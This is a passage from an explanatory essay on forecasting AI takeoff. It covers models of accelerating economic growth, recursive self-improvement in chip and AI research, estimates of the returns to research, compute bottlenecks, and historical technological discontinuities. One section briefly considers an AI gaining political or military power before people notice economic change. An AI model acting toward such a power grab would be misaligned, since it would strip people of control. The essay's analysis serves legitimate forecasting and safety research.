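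In the model, the median date for infinite output is 2047, and the probability that output never explodes is about 10⁻⁶⁹. Infinite output is physically impossible, so Roodman takes the result instead as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. It might grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse after exhausting something it depends on.

Other fits of the same kind give different dates. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues projected an infinite population for Friday 13 November 2026. Hanson's best-fitting curve of this type reached infinity in 2004, with an average error of 10%. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) gives 2052, give or take ten years.

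Hanson's modes fit the data much more closely than his smooth curve, but they use eight parameters instead of three, and extra parameters always improve a fit. Roodman objects that Hanson, like most other writers on the subject, doesn't specify how the errors should behave, so nobody can say how much improvement would justify the extra parameters.

### Half a century without acceleration

The smooth account fits recent history poorly. World output grew at a fairly steady rate from 1950 to 2003, and Hanson reports in IEEE Spectrum that the figures offer little support for recent acceleration. Christiano describes growth over the last forty years as slowing.

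Without the random shocks, Roodman's equation makes the growth rate equal to 1/(B × years left until output becomes infinite). With B at 0.55 and 28 years left in 2019, output should have been growing by about 6.5% a year. It actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Someone testing the simple theory by retrodiction would have to count this gap against it.

The usual explanation is that population stopped responding to income. The loop depends on extra output leading to more people, which it did for most of history. But as incomes rose, the average number of children per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. One theory, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. When higher incomes no longer lead to more children,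 new ideas stop increasing the number of people who can come up with further ideas.

This is a better explanation of why growth stopped accelerating than of why it then stayed so steady. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9% a year to 0.7%. Roodman shows that if technology, capital, population and skills all depend on output, steady growth is almost impossible, and the economy tends either to shrink or to explode. In one simulation, he started the scarcer inputs at 0.03107, and the economy stayed in a poverty trap. When he started them at 0.03117, it eventually exploded. Standard growth models produce steady growth because economists assume that something outside the model, such as population, grows steadily. The last two centuries are therefore hard to explain with the theory of accelerating growth, but no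 equally simple theory predicts them.

Hanson's preferred model also does badly here. In his formula, the growth rate at the moment when two modes are equal is the average of their rates. He put that moment in 2020, when output should have been doubling every 12.5 years and growth should still have been accelerating. The four-mode version, in which output doubles steadily every 15 years, is closer to what happened but still too fast. It is also the version whose forecasts extend to four years.

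*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) presents a third account, in which productivity, the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, grows by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. A gain of two units a year is 2% growth when productivity is 100, but only 1% once it reaches 200. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find the same pattern across countries and periods, and report that professional forecasts fit it too. Over the longer run, Philippon sees the yearly gain jump around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Hanson's account also has rare breaks, but in Philippon's, percentage growth slows between them.

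None of this rules out another acceleration. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Roodman worked, argues in its report on explosive growth that 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to do so, given how much growth has changed over history. The theory also gives a specific reason to expect another acceleration. If AI can do research, spending on it could turn output into new ideas, restoring the link between the two that falling birth rates broke. The recent failure would then reflect the broken link, and wouldn't count against a forecast in which AI restores it. But that forecast depends on how well AI substitutes for researchers, which can't be estimated from the long historical fit.

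### Whether the ancient data can decide

Both accounts rely on figures for periods when nobody counted people or output. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, examined the case for accelerating growth and found it much weaker than its supporters had assumed. His main objection is to the data. The economic historian Brad DeLong calculated premodern output from population, so the output figures for that period mostly reflect population figures, which are rough guesses for most of the world. Garfinkel notes that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

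The evidence for the hunting era is even thinner. Hanson's doubling time is based on estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago, half a million around 750,000 BC, and four million when farming began. An error in one of these numbers would have a limited effect, because the doubling time depends only on the number's logarithm. If the first figure were 100,000 people, the doubling time would rise from about 230,000 years to 375,000. The larger assumption is that growth was steady between these dates. Garfinkel thinks that population change in that era was messy, and that climate and human evolution probably drove most of it.

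The farming era is where the two accounts ought to differ most clearly. These are the population estimates that people in the dispute have generally used:

| Period | World population, start to end (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–3000 BC | 4 to 14 | 0.02% |
| 3000–1000 BC | 14 to 50 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1000 | 50 to 265 | 0.08% |
| AD 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 425 to 610 | 0.18% |
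| 1700–1820 | 610 to 1,000 | 0.41% |

Between the second and fourth rows of the table, typical population rose about thirteenfold. Kremer's theory predicts that the growth rate should also have risen thirteenfold, and an exponent of 0.55 predicts a fourfold rise, but it rose by only half. That looks like a single farming mode. However, growth was much slower in the first row, after farming had begun, and it doubled after 1500, well before factories could have had much effect worldwide. Those rows look more like continuous acceleration.

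Garfinkel ran a regression on the data up to 1700 and got a value for B between about −0.2 and 0.5. He could not reject steady growth, because this range includes zero. In the comments under *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel's paper mostly tests whether B is 1. Any value above zero leads to a singularity, so rejecting 1 does little to settle whether growth was heading toward one.

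Christiano replied that growth must have sped up within the farming era. Suppose population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have multiplied by 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000, over the previous ten thousand years, which nobody thinks happened. But the argument is sensitive to the estimate of growth after AD 1. Christiano notes that if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, perhaps because the AD 1 figure is too low, the same method gives about a hundredfold growth before AD 1, which is far more plausible.

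Garfinkel and Christiano also disagree about what else should count as evidence. Garfinkel gives weight to the qualitative differences between eras. For example, foragers who kept moving could not accumulate much capital, and farming societies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy. He also attributes part of the growth after 1500 to a fluke, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas. Christiano answers that a long list of differences does not explain a sudden change well unless something made them all arise together. If they had arisen at different times, growth would have accelerated smoothly.

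Studies that use radiocarbon-dated remains to estimate ancient populations suggest that farming brought separate population surges in different regions. Roodman liked this part of Garfinkel's paper best, but Christiano suspected that researchers had placed the start of "intensive agriculture" wherever population took off. Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that such data are useless for studying long-run growth.

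Roodman eventually accepted that growth may accelerate in episodes. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, output as high as that of 1820 had a p-value of only about 0.1. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, still calls accelerating growth a reasonable though ambiguous fit. The fit does seem ambiguous, because the data support the claim that growth is far faster now than in antiquity but can't show how it changed in between.

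### Takeoff under each account

The two accounts differ about takeoff. With B at 0.55, the smooth equation implies that the 19-year doubling that ended in 2019 will be followed by doublings of about 13, 9, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1.3 years, and then one of less than a year. Output therefore doubles within four years well before it doubles within one, which meets Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff. The equation meets this test for any B below 2, and even Kremer's data up to 1960 give an estimate of only 1.22.

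Hanson's growth modes point to a fast takeoff instead. He wrote in 2008 that if the next transition were as gradual as the industrial revolution, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of a noticeable change in its growth rate. If growth starts at 5% a year and the excess above 5% multiplies by the same factor each year, growth rates in successive years would be roughly 5%, 6%, 10%, 26% and 100%. Output would rise by only about 54% in the four years before it doubles in one, so this takeoff counts as fast. A transition as sharp as the one to farming would be faster still.

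This is odd, because Hanson is the best-known critic of sudden takeoff. He rejects the idea that a single AI project will overtake the world, but he forecasts a sudden change in the whole economy as many machines replace human labour. The machines wouldn't need to be cleverer than people, because factories can build them much faster than parents can raise children, and the cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown. Growth can therefore be fast by Christiano's test without concentrating power in one system.

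Christiano thinks a new growth mode would be visible earlier than this. He imagines an automated sector that doubles every year or two. By the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to growth, and a year or two later it adds ten. He accepts that this could look like a break in the aggregate figures, but thinks it is unlikely to be abrupt enough to fail his test.

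He draws a weaker lesson for forecasting from history than either model implies. Growth has tended to accelerate at irregular times, on a timescale set by how fast the economy was already growing, so there is a real chance of acceleration each time the economy doubles. He summarizes the historical evidence on whether a takeoff will happen soon as "maybe, maybe not". Even that gives some reason to doubt the common assumption that the next century will resemble the last one, but it doesn't indicate whether a takeoff would last months or years.

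### Output as a measure of takeoff

All of this assumes that a takeoff would appear in economic output. Hanson and Yudkowsky agree on why output usually grows smoothly but draw different conclusions. Hanson argues that improving one part of a large system brings diminishing gains to the whole, so the world economy, which has more parts than anything else people have made, should improve most smoothly. No single technology visibly changed world growth between 1950 and 2003, even though computers spread through the economy during that time.

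Yudkowsky also expects world output to stay on trend, but he expects this to last until a takeoff is over. In the transcript of Yudkowsky and Christiano, he describes output as absorbing sudden changes and returning to trend. AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, became good enough to start replacing other methods, which its predecessor had not, but neither system had much effect on the wider economy. He adds that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would change little. An AI able to build its own advanced machinery would not have to wait through these delays, and nothing would pull output back to trend.

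Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, makes a broader case against using economic output. He argues that growth would be an effect of AI's abilities, so using growth to predict those abilities is like using global temperatures to predict how much fuel people will burn. The point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to change the outcome, is what matters for anyone trying to prevent a disaster. An AI might gain political or military power before companies had automated much of the economy, since automation requires new factories and AI that costs less than human workers. A system that costs $10,000 an hour to run would be too expensive for most jobs but might be well worth the price to a government.

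Kokotajlo also describes the reverse case, in which the decisive AI appears abruptly but high costs and legal restrictions slow its effect on the economy. Output could then still double within four years, as Christiano's test requires. He would rather define takeoff by whether people get warnings from smaller failures, how widely the technology is shared, and how strange the world has already become.

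Kokotajlo cited European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output did not clearly depart from its earlier trend until well after that. One reply was that he had looked at the wrong economy. Britain's population had grown by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast by ancient standards, and then by 0.39% a year until 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that the leading countries were a better guide than the world total, and said that the example supported his argument less than he had thought.

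Output also has the advantage of counting what people will pay for, so a system that does well on tests but changes nothing else does not affect it. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, according to Hanson, so a large and lasting acceleration in growth would be good evidence that machines were replacing human labour in general. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 2* likewise treats the size of the next jump in growth as the key thing to estimate. Output is one of the few measures that allow any comparison with the industrial revolution, although the older figures are poor.

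These reasons support using output to judge the size of a transformation afterwards more than they support relying on it for a warning. Hanson's account suggests looking at individual parts of the economy, because a new growth mode should exist on a small scale before it affects world growth. The number of scientific journals, for instance, doubled about every 15 years from around 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. But many fast-growing activities slow down when they reach the limits of the surrounding economy, and nobody in 1750 could have known that scientific journals would not.

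## Moore's law and the returns to research

World output depends on thousands of technologies, so it is hard to match its growth to the research behind it. A single technology makes a simpler test, and computer chips come up most in the takeoff debate. Moore's law held for about half a century, with a doubling every eighteen months to two years. AIs run on chips, so if AIs took over designing them, each improvement could speed up the search for the next.

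### Kurzweil's chart

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used to show a chart that continued Moore's law far into the future. On it, a $1,000 computer matched a human brain, then became a thousand times as powerful, and then a billion times, all on the same trend. Around 2001, Yudkowsky asked him why the trend should stay the same once there were minds with a billion times as much computing power. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were exactly what would keep Moore's law going.

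Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect. Chips improve because engineers find ways to improve them, so faster engineers should improve them sooner. The doubling time would stay at eighteen months only if chips became harder to design at the same rate as their designers became more capable, and he saw no reason to expect that. He also warned against holding Kurzweil to an answer given on the spot.

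Signals travel along nerve fibres at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and Yudkowsky thinks physics would allow minds that run a million times as fast as ours. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be strange if it still needed eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips. A sceptic can answer that nobody has measured the "difficulty" of chip design the way we can count transistors. Economists know this kind of dispute from the Lucas critique, the argument that a trend may break when the behaviour behind it changes.

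Yudkowsky offers a deliberately naive calculation. Suppose that the researchers run on the chips they design, and that each doubling of chip speed takes them 18 months of their own time. The first doubling takes 18 months by the calendar. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months, the third 4.5, and so on:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

Ten doublings are complete shortly before the end of the third year, and at 36 months the speed becomes infinite.

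The calculation is unrealistic because chips have physical limits, and because chipmakers have to build factories and run experiments, which take time however fast the designers think. It also assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thought, although later ones may be harder. The date would change if researchers benefited from each small gain in speed immediately, instead of waiting for a whole doubling. The same assumptions would then give infinite speed after 18/ln(2), or about 26, months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe the figure either, and concludes only that once researchers run on computers, progress should be far faster than the old trend.

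### Difficulty curves that fit the past

Yudkowsky argues against the objection that an explosion won't happen because chips get harder to improve as they get better. He claims that any regular curve of rising difficulty that prevented an explosion would "falsely retrodict" that human engineers could achieve only slower-than-exponential progress, when their progress was in fact exponential. Rising difficulty could prevent an explosion only if chips became much harder to design just as AIs started designing them, which he considers a miraculous coincidence.

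An equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 makes it possible to check this claim:

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, R is the research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps at any one time. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress, and if researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

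growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Suppose first that the number and speed of the engineers never change, so R is constant. If β is above 0, the growth rate falls as A rises, and progress is slower than exponential. Steady exponential progress requires β to be 0, in which case each doubling is as easy as the last and faster researchers would set off an explosion. So Yudkowsky's claim is correct if research effort is constant.

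But the effort that went into chips was not constant. Each year, growth in R raises the growth rate of A by a factor that depends on λ, and growth in A lowers it by a factor that depends on β. Progress is steady when the two cancel, which happens when λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives

r = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R = λ/β

Economists use r for the returns to research effort, the percentage by which a technology improves for each 1% increase in research when growth is steady.

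Now suppose AIs take over the research, so that chips twice as good support twice as much of it. Replacing R with A in the equation makes the growth rate c × A^(λ−β). This rate increases with A only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. If r is 1, the rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls as A increases.

Two hypothetical technologies show what this means for the historical record. In both, λ is 1 and people have increased their research effort by 10% a year for decades. The first has an r of 2, so it has improved by 20% a year, while the second has an r of 0.5, so it has improved by 5% a year. AIs then take over the research on both technologies.

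| | r = 2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time under human researchers | 3.5 years | 14 years |
| First doubling under AI researchers | 2.9 years | 20 years |
| Second | 2.1 years | 40 years |
| Third | 1.5 years | 80 years |
| Fourth | 1.0 years | 160 years |

Both technologies improved along smooth exponentials before the takeover. The first reaches infinity, in theory, ten years after the takeover. The second gains the same absolute amount every year, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling. The second technology is a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim because its difficulty curve is perfectly regular and fits an exponential past, yet prevents an explosion.

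An explosion could also follow a period of slower-than-exponential progress. This would be possible if r were 2 and the number of engineers had stayed constant until AIs took over. The shape of the past trend is therefore not enough to predict an explosion without comparing how fast the technology improved with how fast research effort grew.

Yudkowsky's paper contains some evidence about that ratio. He notes that Intel invested exponentially more money and researcher-hours in each generation of processors, but that computing power grew even faster. In a footnote he credits Carl Shulman with the remark that Intel does not employ 343 million people, presumably the number it would need if its staff had grown as fast as its chips improved. This implies that r is above 1 for chips, and it supports his argument much better than the smoothness of Moore's law does. He even suggests that some of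 that smoothness could be artificial, since Intel may have adjusted its research budget to meet the industry's expectations as the difficulty of the research rose and fell.

### Measured returns

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. They found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This is weaker evidence against an explosion than it sounds. Over those four decades or so, density grew by about 35% a year, while an 18-fold rise in effort is only about 7% a year, so the ratio is about 5. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above 0, even if r is far above 1.

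Chips are unusual in this respect, since Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of only about a third for the American economy as a whole. Even with an r of 5, the loop in the 36-month sum might not work, because research effort might not rise in step with transistor density. Yudkowsky notes that processors stopped getting faster at their old rate around 2004, even though density stayed on trend. Since then, extra transistors have been more useful for supporting more researchers than for supporting faster ones. He expects more researchers to help less than faster ones, because a hundred people working for one year usually achieve less than ten people working for ten years.

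AI software is a more direct test. Here A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. As AIs that do research become more efficient, the same chips can run more of them, so research effort does rise in proportion to A. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), one leading company's chips could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if AIs of that quality needed no more computing power than today's systems.

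Most estimates of r for software are a little above 1. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default of 1.25, based on work by the research group Epoch AI on fields such as computer vision and computer chess. The model's uncertainty range extends below 1. Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a value of about 1 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reasoning that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They also report that in the available studies, including a 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, better software does not by itself make further improvements easy enough for progress to accelerate, so any acceleration has to come from AI adding to the research effort.

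Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and there were no other obstacles, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The result is sensitive to other assumptions. In Jones's equation with λ at 1 and efficiency initially tripling every year, a tenfold speed-up takes 1.7 years if r is 1.9 but 4.9 years if r is 1.2. If λ is only 0.5, both times double. Faster initial growth in efficiency, which full automation might well bring, would shorten them.

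All of these estimates depend on choosing the right measure of research effort, which is difficult. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the example of chess programs, where the relevant effort could be the number of people working on the best programs or the number working on game-playing programs anywhere. In a young field, the narrower group usually grows much faster. If a program improves by 15% a year while the narrow group grows by 20% and the broad one by 10%, r is 0.75 using the narrow group and 1.5 using the broad one. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it.

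The data are often too poor to show that research effort matters at all. Erdil and colleagues frequently found that no measure of effort predicted progress significantly better than assuming that λ was 0, meaning that effort had no effect. They don't believe that λ is 0, but data that can't rule it out are too weak to determine r precisely. The AI record is also short, and nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power went into many of the models released since 2024.

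### Experiments need computers

AI research needs at least two inputs, thinking by people or AIs and computing power for experiments, although this section has so far treated research effort as a single quantity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. AIs that do research would multiply the amount of thinking, but the supply of chips would not automatically grow with it.

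How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one input can more easily replace another. Suppose thinking and computing power are equally important at first, and AI then multiplies the amount of thinking by a thousand while the number of chips stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in total research effort |
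|---|---|
| 0.5 (thinking is a poor replacement) | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2 (thinking is a good replacement) | 266 times |

In the first row, even unlimited thinking would only double the total.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily computing power and labour can replace each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The two can replace each other fairly easily in their basic model, but not in a second model that accounts for the growing size of the most advanced AI systems. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion from software alone would not be possible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in large models, but they can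 already extrapolate some results from very small experiments.

Even the middle row, an elasticity of 1, makes an explosion considerably harder. Research effort then grows at only a fraction of the rate that thinking does, and that fraction is thinking's share of the work. If the share is a half, doubling the number of AI researchers raises total effort by about 41%, and r has to be above 2 for growth to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If thinking's share is also a third, r has to be above 3, which is higher than any of the AI software estimates above. However, more efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. If small experiments remain useful, the same chips can run more of them each year, and the threshold falls back towards 1. Smarter researchers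 might also need fewer experiments for each discovery.

A shortage of computing power could appear just as AIs arrive, because a sudden abundance of researchers would make chips the scarce input. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument that it would be an unlikely coincidence for progress to become harder at that moment. Human researchers never ran into such a shortage because their numbers and their computers grew together.

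Leaving out computing power can also distort the estimates of r. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the number of researchers doubles. Counting only people gives an r of ln(3)/ln(2), or about 1.6. If computing power for experiments also grows 3.3-fold each year and matters as much as people do, r is only about 1.2, because some of the progress credited to researchers came from the added computing power.

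Some algorithmic improvements may also depend on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that algorithms for the first stage of training became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scales. If a company's computing power stopped growing, many new ideas might bring it little benefit. But companies may have found improvements for large models because those were the models they were building, and they might find others if chips were scarce.

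The returns could also fall because AI improves some parts of the work much more than others. If half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't, making the first process a thousand times as efficient cuts the total cost by only about half. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process as well. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of training more than others. They expect the biggest gains where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and smaller ones in designing new kinds of model.

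### The time each round takes

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, so each improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, developers must design, train and deploy a system before it can help with its successor. Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines the consequences of this delay in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls the time needed for one round of improvement the generation time.

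If there is a shortest possible round, only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to an AI's ability, so its ability stays finite however large the gains are. Ability can reach infinity by a definite date only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on total two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. If the rounds shrink fast enough, even a gain of one unit per round is sufficient for ability to reach infinity.

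Yudkowsky's 36-month sum meets this condition, and so does a similar sum that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Solomonoff's starts with a two-year doubling and reaches infinity after four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speeds need not double each time. It is enough for the tenth generation to be 100 times as fast as the first and the hundredth 10,000 times as fast, but not for them to be only 10 and 100 times as fast. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could make real rounds arbitrarily short.

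If no round can take less than three months, about how long a large training run can take today, Yudkowsky's sum becomes 18 + 9 + 4.5 + 3 + 3 + 3 and so on. Speed doubles four times in the first 34.5 months and every three months after that. It then grows 16-fold each year, compared with about 1.6-fold under the original trend. A minimum generation time therefore keeps speed from ever becoming infinite, but takeoff could still be fast. Ord similarly notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

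He finds it plausible that growth will at first be exponential, at the speed of human research, and then accelerate as AI shortens each round. It would settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off. Eth and Davidson had considered one way of shortening the rounds, in which each AI makes its successor quicker to train, but did not suggest that this could continue indefinitely.

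Kurzweil came to a similar view about infinity, saying it was hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. In 2003 he favoured an equation in which the growth rate of A rises only with the logarithm of A, so growth keeps accelerating but A never becomes infinite in finite time. By then, at least, he was not claiming that superintelligent machines would keep to an eighteen-month doubling.

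Ord's analysis also implies that no measured value of r can settle whether progress will explode. If r is above 1 today, progress should accelerate today, but an explosion depends on the returns at every later level, which nobody has observed. He still counts a high value as some evidence for an explosion and a low one as some evidence against it. He would also measure how r is changing and how short the rounds could become.

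### Whether the loop sustains itself today

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to calculate whether AI already helps AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three numbers: r, which they set at about 1; how much research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable; and how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

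They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Judging from past models, a 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms raises the score by about 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points have to raise research effort by about the same factor, or roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

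The actual figure appears to be lower. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Early evidence did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's staff more recently reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point over those 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is probably too high. They conclude that current feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not reached the threshold, and think newer systems are probably approaching it.

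The conclusion depends on uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list a newer estimate of ten times. Changing this assumption alone raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, which the 9% figure would exceed. But if the true productivity gain were only twofold, that figure would drop to about 4% per point, below the threshold again.

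An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity had risen from double to four times its original level over the last four points, the gain over those points would average about 19% per point, above the original threshold. Nobody has published measurements detailed enough to check this. In a note for the research organisation METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call its calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

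Better data from AI companies would help in measuring r. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much the companies spend running AIs as researchers, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding AIs had grown a hundredfold in six months. Such rapid growth also makes r harder to measure, because dividing the growth of a technology by the growth of research effort gives r only while progress is steady. The method therefore becomes less reliable once an acceleration begins.

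## Sudden jumps in past technologies

Computer chips improved steadily for half a century, but some other technologies have improved abruptly. If such jumps are common, a sudden leap in AI would be less surprising. The most thorough search for them is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by the research group AI Impacts, which last substantially updated it in 2020. It covers 38 trends (37 by another of the group's counts). Among these trends, ten events each brought more than a century's worth of progress at once.

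### Measuring a jump in years

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers first gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. They asked on Facebook and Quora, searched for images of abrupt graphs and offered a bounty, which the magazine *Discover* reported as $50 to $500 for strong examples. They then looked for measures with enough historical data, skipping any that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They left around fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

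For each new record, they calculated how far ahead of schedule it was:

jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would normally have taken 100 years, and 5 years have passed, so the jump is worth 95 years of progress at the old rate. If the earlier trend looks exponential, the calculation uses percentage growth instead. Subtracting the elapsed time means that a century without progress, followed by a century's worth all at once, does not count as a jump.

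AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation of it. This check matters because poor data can make a jump look enormous. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but the researchers may not know about earlier machines. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 was ahead by only 10 to 25 years.

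The search found 88 jumps of at least ten years in 20 of the 38 trends, caused by 63 events. Ten events produced large, robust jumps, and five more produced moderate, robust ones. The other 48 departed from trends that were too unclear to make the departure remarkable. AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten:

| Event | Date | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
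|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
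| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Grace expects that further checking would change many details, but would be surprised if it added or removed more than three events.

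### The first transatlantic cable

Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. The first telegraph cable cut this to hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* estimates that this jump equaled 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate.

The measure is the average speed of a 140-character message, or about 23 words. The cable worked so badly that a 98-word message from Queen Victoria took about 16 hours, so 23 words would have taken about 3.8 hours. Ireland and Newfoundland are roughly 1,700 nautical miles apart, which gives a speed of about 450 knots. The fastest ships managed about 13 knots, and AI Impacts' figures for passenger liners imply that the record was rising by about 0.22 knots a year. The jump is therefore

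(450 − 13) ÷ 0.22 ≈ 2,000 years

Subtracting the few years since the last shipping record makes little difference.

This number depends heavily on the assumed trend. A gain of 0.22 knots is about 1.7% of 13 knots. If ship speeds had been compounding at 1.7% a year instead of rising by a fixed amount, the cable would have been only about 210 years ahead of the trend. That would still count as a large jump, but the estimate would be nine-tenths smaller.

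The choice of measure matters even more. A ship was faster than the cable for messages of over about 1,400 words, so there was no jump for messages that long. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) also finds that between 1840 and 2015 there was no jump of ten years or more in the amount of information people could send multiplied by the distance they could send it. AI Impacts has since found errors in that study but thinks the conclusion probably stands.

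The cable also failed after about six weeks, and the next working one took another eight years. The second was still 1,335 years ahead of the earlier trend, even with the first cable included in that trend.

### Penicillin

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) finds no jump of more than ten years of progress in American syphilis deaths, although doctors generally credit penicillin with the disease's steep decline. The largest departure from the trend was equivalent to five years of progress and came around 1940. Doctors first gave penicillin to a patient in 1941, and in June 1942 there was only enough American penicillin to treat ten people. A national campaign against syphilis had begun in 1938, which may explain some of the early decline. AI Impacts finds the timing strange and says it may have misunderstood something.

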